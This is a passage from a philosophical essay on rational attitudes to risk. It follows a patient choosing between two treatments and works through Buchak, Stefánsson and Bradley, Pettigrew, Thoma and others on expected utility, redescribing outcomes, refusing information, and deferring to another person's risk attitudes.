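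Much depends on how the patient measures riskiness. The simplest measure is the standard deviation, which is 5.4 years for Treatment 2. If each year of standard deviation bothers her as much as losing 0.3 years of life, she values Treatment 2 at −1.8 − 1.62 = −3.42, the same as before. If she is also offered a Treatment 3, with a 99% chance of losing 2 years and a 1% chance of losing none, it can't leave her worse off than Treatment 1. But its average is −1.98, and its standard deviation of about 0.2 lowers its value by another 0.06, so she values it at −2.04 and chooses Treatment 1 instead, which is hard to defend. Buchak's limits on the risk function exclude such choices, and a defender of Weirich's principle would need a measure of risk that also excludes them.

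Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen (2020), in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, show that Stefánsson and Bradley's framework allows a similar separation. A prospect has an instrumental value, which comes from the outcomes it might lead to, and an intrinsic value, which comes from how it distributes the chances among them. For the patient who values Treatment 2 at −3.42, these are −1.8 and −1.62. The intrinsic value is itself an average, because she may feel differently about having run the risk depending on how things turn out:

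0.1·V(the risk, given that she loses 18 years) + 0.9·V(the risk, given that she loses none) = −1.62

A patient who minds having been at risk equally whether things go well or badly would have −1.62 for both outcomes. If she minds it only when things go badly, the figures are −16.2 for the bad outcome and 0 for the good one. People can also like a risk given one outcome and dislike it given another. For example, Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen's character Ruth values winning against the odds but may also dislike losing when she was likely to lose.

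They also find that Jeffrey's axioms restrict these intrinsic values. If the intrinsic value of each prospect that someone thinks she might face is weighted by her credence that she will face it, the total must be zero. This is because, in Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of losing 18 years is already an average over the ways she might lose them. So the −1.62 measures how much worse she finds the chances in Treatment 2 than the chances she might otherwise have faced. She can't dislike every risk equally, which makes this value less "intrinsic" than its name suggests.

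### Writing the risk into the outcome

A patient who minds the risk only when it goes badly could describe her attitude without mentioning chances. She could say that losing 18 years is worse if she turned down a treatment that would have cost her only two. Decision theorists call this *redescribing the outcomes*, and it leaves the rule of maximising expected utility unchanged. She prefers Treatment 1 if turning it down makes the loss of 18 years worse by the equivalent of more than 2 extra years. At exactly 2, the expected loss from turning it down is 0.1 × (18 + 2) = 2 years, the same as the loss from Treatment 1.

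The strategy's best-known use is on Allais's choices. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson describe the common explanation that ending up with nothing is worse when you could have had a prize for sure. The $0 in L3 becomes "nothing, after turning down a certain million", while the $0 in L1 and L2 remains ordinary bad luck. The two decisions no longer share all their outcomes, so the contradiction disappears.

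How plausible this is depends on how much more someone values $5 million than $1 million. If nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, L4 beats L3 only if having turned down the million makes getting nothing worse by more than nine times the value of $1 million. If $5 million is worth only 1.2 times as much as $1 million, a little more than the value of $1 million is enough. Regret can therefore explain the choices of people who would gain little from the extra $4 million, but the explanation looks strained for anyone who would gain a lot.

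Pettigrew, in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, redescribes outcomes systematically, so that maximising expected utility reproduces every preference that Buchak's rule permits. Utilities attach to pairs of an outcome and an act, such as "losing 18 years through Treatment 2". To find the utility of a pair, Pettigrew takes the utility of getting the outcome for certain and multiplies it by

[r(chance of at least this outcome) − r(chance of a better one)] / (chance of this outcome)

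With r(p) = p², the factor for losing 18 years is (1 − 0.81)/0.1 = 1.9. Losing 18 years through Treatment 2 therefore has a utility of 1.9 × (−18) = −34.2, which is nearly twice as bad as losing them for certain. Losing none has a utility of 0 whatever its factor, so the expected utility of Treatment 2 is 0.1 × (−34.2) = −3.42.

But these figures depend on where we put the scale's arbitrary zero. If we instead give losing 18 years a utility of 0 and losing none a utility of 18, then losing 18 years through Treatment 2 is no worse than losing them for certain, while keeping them through Treatment 2 is worth 16.2 rather than 18. The patient makes the same choices either way. Pettigrew's formula reproduces her preferences, but we can't use it to determine whether she minds losing a gamble or gets less out of winning one.

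### Can any choice be explained this way?

Buchak objects that if every act has outcomes that no other act shares, we can't use a person's choices on one occasion to predict their choices on another. Pettigrew avoids this by using a single risk function to fix all the factors, but his account then still depends on the risk function, only under a different description.

Buchak's other objection is that decision theory is about choosing means to ends, and pairing an outcome with an act mixes the two. Pettigrew replies that people sometimes do care how an outcome comes about. In an example he adapts from Bernard Williams, a person may reasonably think that a prisoner's death is worse at her own hands than at a firing squad's. That is true, but someone who has killed has an obvious reason to care about it. It is harder to see why losing 18 years should be nearly twice as bad for the patient because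 the loss was improbable.

A more general worry is that redescription can excuse anything. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss Amartya Sen's example of someone who takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smaller one when offered only the two smallest. This breaks a basic rule of consistent choice, that someone who picks an item from a larger set should still pick it from a smaller set that contains it. If we describe the slices as "largest" and "second-largest", she politely takes the second-largest each time. But the two sets then no longer overlap in a simple way, so her choices avoid breaking the rule only because it no longer applies to them.

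Baccelli and Mongin judge a redescription by whether it still works when developed with the tools of decision theory, rather than rejecting all redescriptions. In the Allais case, they use existing theories of regret and disappointment and find that the developed version can preserve the threatened axiom of expected utility theory or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

Other philosophers try to limit redescription in advance. John Broome proposes that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and Johan Gustafsson proposes something similar. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects such limits. If someone irrationally prefers x to y and chooses x, Schwarz thinks she has acted as she should, given what she wants, and that her desire is at fault. Schwarz also accepts that any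 behaviour can be made to fit expected utility theory, because we can always imagine a person whose only goal is to behave in that way. Schwarz treats the theory as a general account of how goals, beliefs and actions fit together. Economists want a theory that predicts what people will buy, and Schwarz allows that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, may be right that redescription is impractical for some of their purposes.

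Schwarz's position is coherent, but it weakens the case for treating risk attitudes as desires. If every possible choice fits some desire, the patient's choice of Treatment 1 is no evidence that she has a desire about chances. Her doctor doesn't get much help from Broome's limit either, because to apply it he must first decide whether it is rational to care about chances. He needs evidence besides her choices.

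### Wanting a likely prize more

Two experiments reported in 2022 used people's ratings of their desires rather than their choices. The experimenters told participants how likely they were to win an item and asked how much they desired winning it. The experimenters didn't ask how much participants valued the chance itself, supposing they won, because that question takes for granted the attitude they were looking for.

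Someone who cares only about the item should want to win it equally at any odds. If she interprets the question as how much better off winning would make her than just holding the ticket, she should want it less at good odds, because the ticket was already worth more. But participants in both experiments wanted the item more when they were more likely to win it. The experimenters took this as support for including risk attitudes in the description of outcomes, as Stefánsson and Bradley do, rather than in a separate function.

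Some participants may have misunderstood and rated the lottery ticket, which is worth more at better odds. Three outliers reported desires 5, 8 and 13 times as strong at the higher probability. The effect remained significant without them (p < 0.001 in both experiments), but excluding outliers wouldn't remove people who made the same mistake but gave less extreme answers. Another, more ordinary explanation is that people begin to think of a likely prize as already theirs. Even if participants cared about the chances, the ratings don't show that this is why people choose cautiously, especially when they stand to lose years of life.

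### Questions to ask once the result is known

The patient's doctor could similarly ask whether, if she took Treatment 2 and lost no time, she would still think it bad that she had faced a 10% chance of losing 18 years. If she would, he should check that she isn't thinking of the anxiety. If she would stop minding the risk once a pill removed her worry, then she wants peace of mind, and expected utility theory can include worry as an outcome like any other.

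He could then ask her to imagine that she lost the 18 years. If she says this would be worse than losing them to an illness with no other treatment, because she could have chosen Treatment 1, her attitude is about regret or responsibility, and redescribing the outcome captures that well. To find out whether the probability itself matters to her, he would have to keep the rejected alternative the same, vary only the odds, and ask whether losing 18 years would be worse at a 10% risk than at a 5% risk.

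People do sometimes care about chances in this way. A mother with one treat and two children may toss a coin for it and be glad afterwards that both had a chance, even though one got nothing, because she cares about fairness. The patient, by contrast, may say that neither result would be any better or worse because of the odds, but that she would still choose Treatment 1. If she also counts all her years equally, Stefánsson and Bradley's theory can't account for her choice. She might be pursuing those years in the cautious way that Buchak describes, or she might have misjudged what Treatment 2 is worth.

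## Risk attitudes as mistakes about what a gamble is worth

The *quasi-epistemic view* treats a risk attitude like an estimate, which can be wrong and be corrected. On this view, given a person's utilities and credences, each gamble has one correct value for her, which is its expected utility. If she values the gamble differently, she has tried to work out the correct value and got it wrong. A doctor who held this view would treat the patient's −3.42 for Treatment 2 like a misread test result, and anyone who knew her utilities and credences could recompute what she should have chosen.

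The patient's error could be a distorted belief about the probability, or she could have the probability right and still misjudge what the gamble is worth.

### A distorted belief about the probability

A risk-neutral patient who mistakes the 10% risk for 19% values Treatment 2 exactly as a cautious patient with r(p) = p² does. But if both were offered one extra year for certain instead of the drug with a 10% chance of adding 18 years, the first would keep the drug and the second would take the year. An observer can therefore use patients' choices to distinguish a fixed false belief from a risk function.

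A belief that is always distorted towards the worse outcome is harder to detect from choices. Suppose a third patient puts the chance of a 10% event at 19% when it would hurt her and at 1% when it would help her. She then maximises expected utility using these probabilities, and makes the same choices as the cautious patient about both the treatment and the drug. If she distorts every probability by the same formula, the two patients agree about every gamble. Buchak's conditions exclude a pessimist whose ranking of events by likelihood changes with what depends on them, but this patient's ranking never changes, since she always thinks a 20% event is more likely than a 10% event with the same consequences. No set of choices could therefore distinguish her from the cautious patient.

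The economists Enrico Diecidue and Peter Wakker discuss two kinds of pessimist in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (2001). One irrationally believes that bad events happen more often than they do, as in Murphy's law. The other knows the probabilities and deliberately pays more attention to the worse outcomes when deciding. The same weights describe both, but only the first is mistaken about how likely bad events are.

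The doctor can learn more by asking the patient about the risk than by watching her choose. He might ask how many of a hundred patients like her would lose 18 years under Treatment 2. If she says nineteen, he should show her the records. If she says ten and still wants Treatment 1, he has no false belief to correct. Thoma's patient knows that the risk is 10%, so any mistake she is making must be in how she uses that probability.

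### A bad estimate of the value

It might seem that Savage's theorem about consistent preferences already shows what the right estimate is. But Pettigrew (2014), in *Buchak on risk and rationality II*, points out that such a theorem assumes a rule for combining beliefs and desires and then finds numbers to fit it. The same preferences also fit a rule that squares each probability and each utility before adding up, as long as we adjust the numbers to suit. Pettigrew therefore argues for expected utility directly, drawing on the statistician Bruno de Finetti:

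1. A person should prefer one option to another exactly when her estimate of its utility is higher.
2. Her estimate of any quantity should be her expectation of it, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by her credences.
3. So she should prefer the option with the higher expected utility.

Pettigrew supports the first premise with an example about wine. If all you want is as much wine as possible, and you estimate that the left-hand bottle holds more than the right-hand one, it seems irrational to prefer the right-hand bottle. Utility is supposed to measure everything you want, so it should seem just as irrational to prefer an option that you estimate has less utility.

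The second premise assumes that estimates are better the closer they are to the truth. If a glass holds 80 ml, an estimate of 79 ml is better than one of 73 ml. To score several estimates together, de Finetti squares each error and adds up the squares. Credences count as estimates too, with a true proposition worth 1 and a false one worth 0. De Finetti proved that if someone's estimates don't match her expectations, or her credences don't add up to 1, some other set of figures is closer to the truth whatever happens. If she meets both conditions, no other set is at least as close in every case.

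Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, works through an example. A fair coin is about to land, and you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A winning bet is worth 100, a losing bet 0, and not betting 50. Someone with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25. If the coin lands heads, the squared errors are:

| Option | Actual value | Average | Squared error | Cautious value | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
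| Bet on heads | 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 25 | 5,625 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 25 | 625 |
| No bet | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5,000 | | 6,250 |

If the coin lands tails, the errors in the first two rows swap and the totals stay the same, so the cautious figures are further from the truth either way. But this doesn't imply anything about her winnings, because she will choose not to bet, and no other option is certain to do better.

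The result looks different for the patient, because she has no mirror image of Treatment 2 to value as well. If she loses no years, −1.8 is closer to the truth than −3.42, but if she loses 18, −3.42 is closer. De Finetti's theorem still guarantees a set of figures that is closer to the truth overall than hers in both cases, but any such set also changes her credence. With utility counted in years, every coherent set that beats hers puts the risk at just under 19%. The nearest one barely changes her value for Treatment 2, to −3.41, but replaces her correct belief about the risk with the risk-neutral patient's false belief.

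Pettigrew could reply that the medical evidence fixes her credence at 10%, so her value for the treatment has to move. That is reasonable, but the case for −1.8 then no longer rests on the theorem. It rests instead on −1.8 having the smallest average squared error, and the two sides dispute whether she should go by the average. The case also depends on squaring the error. Pettigrew notes that a broad family of other measures would do, but the plain size of the error isn't among them. By that measure, the best estimate of her loss would be zero, which is exactly right nine times in ten.

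### The premise that Buchak rejects

Buchak makes two replies. The weaker one is that a cautious person will object to counting all errors equally, since being right about bad results matters more to her than being right about good ones. It is weaker because it still treats the value she gives the gamble as an estimate, and then makes an estimate's accuracy depend on whether the result is good or bad. Most people would say a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is equally inaccurate on pleasant and unpleasant days.

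The other reply rejects the first premise. According to Buchak, the value of an option is an assessment of how good it is as a means to one's ends, compared with the alternatives, rather than an estimate of how well it will turn out. People who make the same estimates may therefore assess means differently. Buchak accepts the drawback that, if risk-weighted expected utility is a correct theory, we can't describe a person who follows it as trying to value her options accurately, at least on any ordinary understanding of accuracy.

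This implication seems acceptable. An engineer who thinks that a footbridge will probably hold ten tonnes may rate it for six without making an arithmetical mistake. The wine example is also less persuasive when the estimates are uncertain. Suppose the left-hand bottle is equally likely to hold 750 ml or nothing, while the right-hand bottle certainly holds 350 ml. The expected amount in the left-hand bottle is 375 ml, which is not one of the amounts it might hold. Someone who wants only wine and takes the right-hand bottle may be too cautious, but she hasn't contradicted her own estimates.

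Pettigrew identifies a possible mistake. If the patient says that patients on Treatment 2 lose about three and a half years on average, she is wrong, and the doctor should tell her. But if she says that they lose 1.8 years on average and that she would rather not risk losing 18, the doctor needs a further reason to call her preference an error of estimation.

Pettigrew doesn't want to condemn the preference either. *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (Pettigrew 2015), the published version, combines the argument with the redescription of outcomes that accommodates every preference Buchak's theory allows. The argument therefore counts against choosing Treatment 1 only if the redescription doesn't fit the patient. It wouldn't fit if the odds made neither result better or worse for her.

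### Averages and the long run

A more practical argument for going by the average is that, over enough independent choices with similar stakes, someone who always takes the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly come out ahead of someone who accepts a lower expected value for safety each time.

The standard example comes from Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Samuelson offered a colleague a coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, and the chance of losing money overall is about 1 in 2,300.

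Samuelson thought the colleague was confused and called his reasoning a fallacy of large numbers. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however the earlier ones had changed his wealth. Then he would turn down the hundredth bet whatever had happened in the first 99. Knowing that, he should treat the 99th as the last and turn it down too, and so on back to the first. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse one bet at every relevant level of wealth must refuse the whole package. The result does not hold without the condition about wealth. Whelan (2024) notes in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* that Stephen Ross and others have given examples of people who maximise expected utility and refuse a single bet but accept many together.

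Others argue in the opposite direction. They say the package is so attractive that refusing it would be foolish, so refusing the single bet must also be a mistake. If they are right, much ordinary caution is irrational. For example, a laptop warranty usually costs more than it pays out on average. A firm that bought a hundred laptops would probably decline the warranties, so by this reasoning someone who buys one laptop should decline too.

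Stefánsson points out in *Is risk aversion irrational?* that both versions depend on *event-wise dominance*, the principle that if you prefer one option to another given each of several events, one of which must happen, you should prefer it now. The colleague would rather not add another bet whatever the results of the first 99, so by this principle he must prefer 99 bets to 100. But those results don't settle how the hundredth toss will land, and if he wins it, he is better off with the extra bet. Someone who cares about the spread of outcomes across the whole package can also say that a hundredth bet is less threatening than a single one, because losing it would usually just take $100 off a large gain. Stefánsson concludes that the argument assumes a principle that defenders of caution already have reason to reject.

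Buchak's rule fits the colleague well. If he values every dollar equally and r(p) = p², one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25 to him, and two together are worth −$12.50. Three are worth about $9 and a hundred are worth more than $4,000, so he accepts any package of three or more.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, turns this success into an objection. People are seldom offered a hundred bets at once, but they face similar small risks throughout their lives, such as whether to take an unreliable train to work or try a restaurant that is sometimes very good. Suppose the colleague faces his bet once a day for a hundred days. Decision theorists describe two ways he might approach the series. If he is a *resolute* chooser, he picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, so he takes every bet. If he is a *sophisticated* chooser, he predicts what he will prefer on each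 later day and treats those choices as settled. He foresees that he will refuse the last bet, and therefore the one before it, and so on back to the first, so he refuses them all. He would even pay thousands of dollars at the outset for someone to force him to take the bets.

Critics of expected utility theory often recommend resolute choice for this reason. But a resolute chooser who follows Buchak's rule has to consider how her present choice fits with the others she expects to face. Thoma adds the common assumption that a simplified description of a decision is acceptable only if the person is justified in thinking that a complete one would lead to the same choice. A complete description would include all the risks of her life, and the longer the series of bets, the closer the value of each bet comes to its average. Someone who follows Buchak's rule across a lifetime will therefore choose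 much as an expected utility maximiser would, with little of the everyday caution the rule was meant to justify.

A defender can let people consider one choice at a time, but Thoma thinks this also creates a problem. Two people with the same risk function could then act quite differently because they had grouped their decisions differently, so the function would no longer describe a steady disposition.

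None of this shows that −$25 is a bad estimate of what the single bet is worth. The colleague's mistake, if he makes one, is about what his options are. If he wants the gains from a hundred bets but refuses each bet when it is offered, he is imprudent by his own standards. Buchak's theory also applies to less of everyday life than it first seemed to.

The patient's position is different, because she can't expect to face her choice many times. Even if she could, repetition would change her preference slowly, because the averages of the two treatments differ by only 0.2 years, while the standard deviation of Treatment 2 is 5.4 years. With r(p) = p², she would have to face the same choice about 230 times, adding up the years, before she preferred to choose Treatment 2 every time. A hospital might see that many such patients, but the losses would fall on different people. Other uncertainty about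 her lifespan reduces the advantage of Treatment 1, as it did when her natural lifespan followed a bell curve, but doesn't necessarily remove that advantage.

### The sure-thing principle

Event-wise dominance is closely related to the principle that Allais's choices violate. In Ahmed's presentation, the lotteries depend on a number drawn at random from 1 to 100:

| Lottery | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
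|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L3 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L4 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

L1 and L2 pay the same as each other if the number is 12 or higher, and so do L3 and L4. On the first eleven numbers, L3 pays the same as L1, and L4 the same as L2. Savage's *sure-thing principle* requires a person comparing two options to ignore the cases in which they pay the same. Anyone who prefers L1 to L2 must therefore prefer L3 to L4, so people who choose L1 over L2 and L4 over L3 violate the principle. Stefánsson shows that event-wise dominance implies the sure-thing principle, as long as the person can always say which of two options she would prefer given an event.

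Ahmed supports dominance with an example that doesn't involve certainty. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y, and you can choose between two coin flips. The first gives you X on heads and a fee on tails, and the second gives you Y on heads and the same fee on tails. It seems obvious that you should prefer the first flip, but Buchak's rule allows you to prefer the second.

Buchak and Stefánsson both accept a weaker principle, *state-wise dominance*, which applies only when one option is at least as good as another in every fully specified state of the world. It doesn't rank L4 above L3, because L3 pays more on numbers 2 to 11, or X above Y, because Y may be the winning ticket. Stefánsson argues that a reason for preferring an option must lie in some state where it does better, and the weaker principle already meets that requirement. On this account, the tickets are like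 the colleague's hundredth bet. A ticket that is attractive alone may be less attractive as part of a larger gamble, because its place among the better and worse outcomes has changed.

This makes the rule coherent, but the preference for Y-on-heads is still odd. If someone ends up holding the ticket she likes less, her only defence of that preference seems to be that the whole flip looked safer to her beforehand.

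Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, offers a different defence, arguing that instrumental rationality imposes requirements such as the sure-thing principle only on people who also want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Someone without that desire can violate the principle and still pursue her ends well. Even if this goes too far, it changes the criticism from one about estimation to one about steadiness, because a person can violate the principle while all her estimates are correct.

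In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), Briggs adds a practical complaint, arguing that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. The example is buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Someone who maximises expected utility can work out separately how good the purchase is if the yogurt is cursed and if it isn't, then combine the two figures. Under Buchak's rule, the value of one part can depend on the other.

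Buchak shows that this is only partly true. In the example, a cursed yogurt is worth between −50 and −30, and one without a curse between 10 and 30. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so the buyer can still calculate what each group contributes. She can't do the same for yogurts with and without a topping, because those groups overlap in value. Buchak suggests that this matches how people think, since a buyer should worry about the curse before the topping. Simplifying her decisions is still harder for her, but that only means more effort and gives her no reason to think her values are wrong.

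### Refusing to know more

Because it violates the sure-thing principle, Buchak's rule can also give a cautious person a reason to refuse free information, even when the information affects nothing except her choice. Someone who maximises expected utility never has such a reason. She can always ignore the information, and if she acts on it, she expects to do better on average.

If the prizes in L3 and L4 are worth 0, 1 and 2 to her and r(p) = p², L4 is worth 1 and L3 is worth 0.9901, so she prefers L4. Before she chooses, a friend offers to tell her whether the number drawn is 11 or lower. If it is, L3 has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million and is worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, while L4 is still worth 1, so she would switch to L3. If the number is 12 or higher, both lotteries pay $1 million, but Ahmed adds one dollar to L3's prize in that case so that she would switch then too. She would therefore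 end up with L3 whatever the friend told her, even though she prefers L4 before hearing the answer. If she can't trust herself to ignore the answer, she should ask her friend not to tell her.

Briggs strengthens the objection by adding a bonus worth 0.005 for hearing the friend's answer. She foresees that if she accepts, she will take L3, for a total of about 0.995, which is still less than L4's value of 1. So she declines the answer and the bonus and keeps L4. But she could have accepted both and kept L4, which would have been worth 1.005. Her choice is worse than that alternative whatever number comes up.

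In reply, Buchak asks which options were open to the chooser. If she is a sophisticated chooser, her later choice is no more under her control now than another person's would be, so she could never choose "take the bonus and keep L4" at a single moment. If two people each acted sensibly and got a result neither wanted, we would call them unlucky in their situation rather than irrational, and Buchak thinks the same can be true of one person at two times. If she is a resolute chooser, she takes the bonus, hears the answer and sticks to L4, so she loses nothing. But she can't treat her later choices as outside her control and also hold that rationality applies to her whole series of choices. Buchak accepts this as a drawback of the theory.

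Buchak also defends her refusal to listen by arguing that true information can mislead. Suppose the number drawn is 1. Hearing that it is 11 or lower raises her credence that it lies between 2 and 11 from 10% to about 91%. She then takes L3 and gets nothing instead of a million dollars. Before she hears the answer, that risk outweighs the possible benefit for her.

Ahmed finds this unconvincing. Before she hears the answer, she thinks it isn't worth acting on, but afterwards she thinks it is, whichever answer she hears. She can foresee this, so Ahmed argues that she must expect to make some sort of mistake in at least one of the two cases. Buchak answers that neither point of view is better, because each is appropriate to what the person knows at the time. Ahmed's objection seems stronger, because the later point of view includes everything she knew before and one more fact, and people ordinarily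 prefer the judgement they would make with more of the facts.

### A free test for the patient

The same problem can arise with the two treatments. Suppose a free and harmless test would sort patients into two groups of equal size. In one group, Treatment 2 carries a 5% risk of losing 18 years, and in the other a 15% risk, so that the risk for an untested patient is still 10%. With r(p) = p², the patient would respond as follows:

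- If her risk is 5%, Treatment 2 is worth −18 + 18 × 0.95² = −1.76. She prefers it to Treatment 1.
- If her risk is 15%, Treatment 2 is worth −18 + 18 × 0.85² = −5.00. She stays with Treatment 1.

Before the test, she can value the plan of taking it and acting on the result. She would have a 2.5% chance of losing 18 years, a 50% chance of losing 2 and a 47.5% chance of losing none:

−18 + 16 × 0.975² + 2 × 0.475² = −2.34

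Treatment 1 without the test is worth −2, so she refuses the test.

Her refusal makes some sense. Treatment 1 would spare her any chance of losing 18 years, whereas with the test she would have a 1 in 40 chance of that loss, because she might switch treatments after seeing the result. But the test would also reduce her average loss by more than six months, from 2 years to 1.45. She would rather not find out her risk, even though she would accept it if she knew it was 5%.

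Whether she refuses the test depends on how cautious she is. With r(p) = p¹·², she still prefers Treatment 1 when there is no test, valuing it at −2 years against about −2.14 for the alternative. But she values testing and acting on the result at −1.66, so she welcomes the test. Preferring Treatment 1 therefore doesn't by itself commit her to refusing this information, although anyone whose risk function isn't neutral would refuse information in some situation.

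She also doesn't misjudge anything when she refuses. She knows the risk in each group and correctly predicts her own later choice. Her caution before the test conflicts with her caution after it, which may be a reason for her to be less cautious. This conflict is the most serious practical objection to a strongly convex risk function, but the objection is that she is imprudent over time, whereas the quasi-epistemic view requires that she has made a mistaken estimate.

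The doctor can raise it with her without claiming that she has one. Before ordering the test, he can ask what she would do if her risk turned out to be 5%. If she would keep Treatment 1 regardless, the test is no use to her. If she would switch, he can ask why she would rather choose without knowing which group she is in.

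## Whether the reasons for deferring to values extend to risk attitudes

Suppose the patient loses consciousness before she can choose, and her doctor has to choose for her. He knows that she counts all her years equally, accepts the 10% figure and would have taken Treatment 1. He agrees with her about the outcomes and the odds, so the only thing left to settle is which attitude to risk he should use. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma distinguishes three rules he might follow:

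- *Permissive*: he may use any rational attitude to risk, including his own.
- *Required*: he must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever hers is.
- *Deferential*: he must use her attitude if he knows it, or his best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out.

She gets Treatment 1 under the deferential rule, Treatment 2 under a requirement of risk neutrality, and whichever of the two the doctor chooses under the permissive rule.

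The patient's caution may be rational, but that alone doesn't oblige the doctor to defer to it, because it would be just as rational for the doctor to be risk-neutral. An attitude can also be rational but wrong to apply to other people. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, notes that indifference to suffering is unethical even though it may not be irrational.

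Intuitions differ too. Buchak thinks people ordinarily recognise a duty to defer, while the philosopher Luc Bovens thinks that someone choosing for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be. Thoma therefore asks why anyone should defer to another person's values when a choice involves no risk, and whether the same reasons apply to risk attitudes.

### Four reasons to defer to values

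Philosophers give four main reasons for following a person's own values when choosing for her:

- Wellbeing: getting what she wants is what makes her life go well.
- Evidence: her preferences are the best available guide to what is good for her. Mill argued that officials who ignore people's own views about their good will probably get it wrong.
- Autonomy: respecting her as a person means letting her judgement govern her life. This reason is strongest when the chooser is her proxy, deciding something she would ordinarily have decided herself.
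- State neutrality: a government shouldn't favour one conception of the good life over another.

The arguments from wellbeing and evidence support deferring to a person because deference benefits her, while autonomy and neutrality could require it even if she did no better as a result.

Thoma thinks all four reasons for deferring to values extend to the patient's caution if it is a desire about chances, as Stefánsson and Bradley hold. The chance is then one more thing she cares about, so a doctor who already defers to her desire for more years has no obvious reason to ignore her desire to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 18 years.

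Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, gives a reason to doubt that risk attitudes help determine wellbeing. Suppose you care only about a stranger's wellbeing, and you know that he is in pain. You could learn either that he is risk-averse and in less pain, or that he is risk-seeking and in more pain. If risk attitudes helped determine wellbeing, being sufficiently risk-seeking could make up for some extra pain, and you would sometimes be indifferent between the two pieces of news. Cibinel thinks you should hope for less pain, whatever his attitude to risk.

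The example is persuasive about pain, but it won't convince someone who already thinks that fair or safe prospects can be good for a person in themselves, and Cibinel doesn't consider it conclusive. It also doesn't weaken autonomy and neutrality as reasons for deference, since people can ask others to respect desires that have little to do with their own wellbeing, such as a wish about their funeral.

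### An adviser who gambles and wins

Thoma offers a case that separates desires about chances from ways of pursuing other desires. Someone choosing for you picks Treatment 2, although you would have picked Treatment 1, and you lose no years. If your caution was a desire about chances, you still missed out on something, because you wanted to avoid that 10% chance and you faced it. If your caution was only a way of pursuing more years, you got everything you wanted, including two years you would have lost by choosing Treatment 1.

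The test can fail to detect some desires about chances. According to the analysis in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, a person may mind a risk only if it turns out badly, so she would miss nothing when the adviser's gamble succeeds.

If her caution is purely instrumental, reasons based on what is good for her don't support deferring to it. What is good for her is more years of life, and the doctor is pursuing that whichever treatment he picks. Her caution might still point to something he has missed, such as a child she wants to see through school, but that would be evidence about her values, and in this case he already knows her values.

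Buchak's position on this seems to have changed. In work on trials of HIV cures, Buchak held that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in her interest. Thoma reports a later account, by Jacob Nebel and Buchak, on which her own attitude doesn't help determine this. One gamble is better for her than another if all reasonable risk attitudes rank it higher. If reasonable attitudes rank the two differently, it is indeterminate which is better for her.

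On that account, a doctor who gives the cautious patient Treatment 2 hasn't given her something worse, but he can't say he has given her something better either. So he can't use the means paternalist's usual excuse, that he interfered for her good.

A person whose attitude to risk is overridden may also have a complaint that doesn't depend on being made worse off. Suppose a broker bets a client's savings without permission and doubles them. The client has lost nothing she wanted, but she can reasonably dismiss him because the decision wasn't his to make. So even if an attitude to risk concerns only the means to a person's ends, others may not be free to override it. Whether they are depends on how far autonomy and neutrality protect a person's choice of means.

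### The left-hand lettuce

The reasons for deferring to people's values don't protect every choice of means. In an example of Thoma's, you are buying one of two heads of lettuce that look equally good, and you take the one on the left, as you always do when two equivalent things are side by side. This habit is an instrumental attitude, because it selects one of several suitable means to your end. But a friend who shops for you has no good reason to copy it, and doesn't disrespect you by taking the lettuce on the right. If a patient's caution about risk were an arbitrary habit like this, a doctor could ignore it too.

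Unlike the lettuces, the treatments aren't interchangeable. The patient could lose 18 years under Treatment 2, and she is the one affected by the result. This gives the doctor a reason to choose carefully, but a careful doctor could still pick either treatment. The doctor has a reason to defer to the patient's caution only if it is what the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen calls a "morally significant feature of a person".

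A patient's attitude to risk might be significant, and not just a quirk, because it is part of her character and she would hardly recognise herself in a life of bolder choices. Or it might be significant because it is a policy she has adopted about how to weigh good and bad chances, as Murray and Buchak argue. But Thoma doubts that other people must follow such a policy. According to Michael Bratman, whose work on policies Murray and Buchak draw on, a person has reason to stick to her own policies because she wants to govern herself. That reason doesn't apply to her doctor, who doesn't govern himself by following her policy.

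Nearly everyone wants an agent to pursue their ends, but a cautious person may not want the agent to copy her caution. She might hire a bolder investment manager because she knows she is too timid with money.

The doctor should therefore want to know how she would like others to choose for her, as well as how she chooses for herself. If she told him to avoid the gamble and he agreed to act as her proxy, he has a strong reason to give her Treatment 1. That reason comes from her instruction and his agreement, so he would have the same kind of reason if she had asked him for the left-hand lettuce. If she left no instruction, her caution in her own choices is some evidence of what she would have asked for, but weaker evidence than her values provide, because she might be one of the people who prefer an agent bolder than they are.

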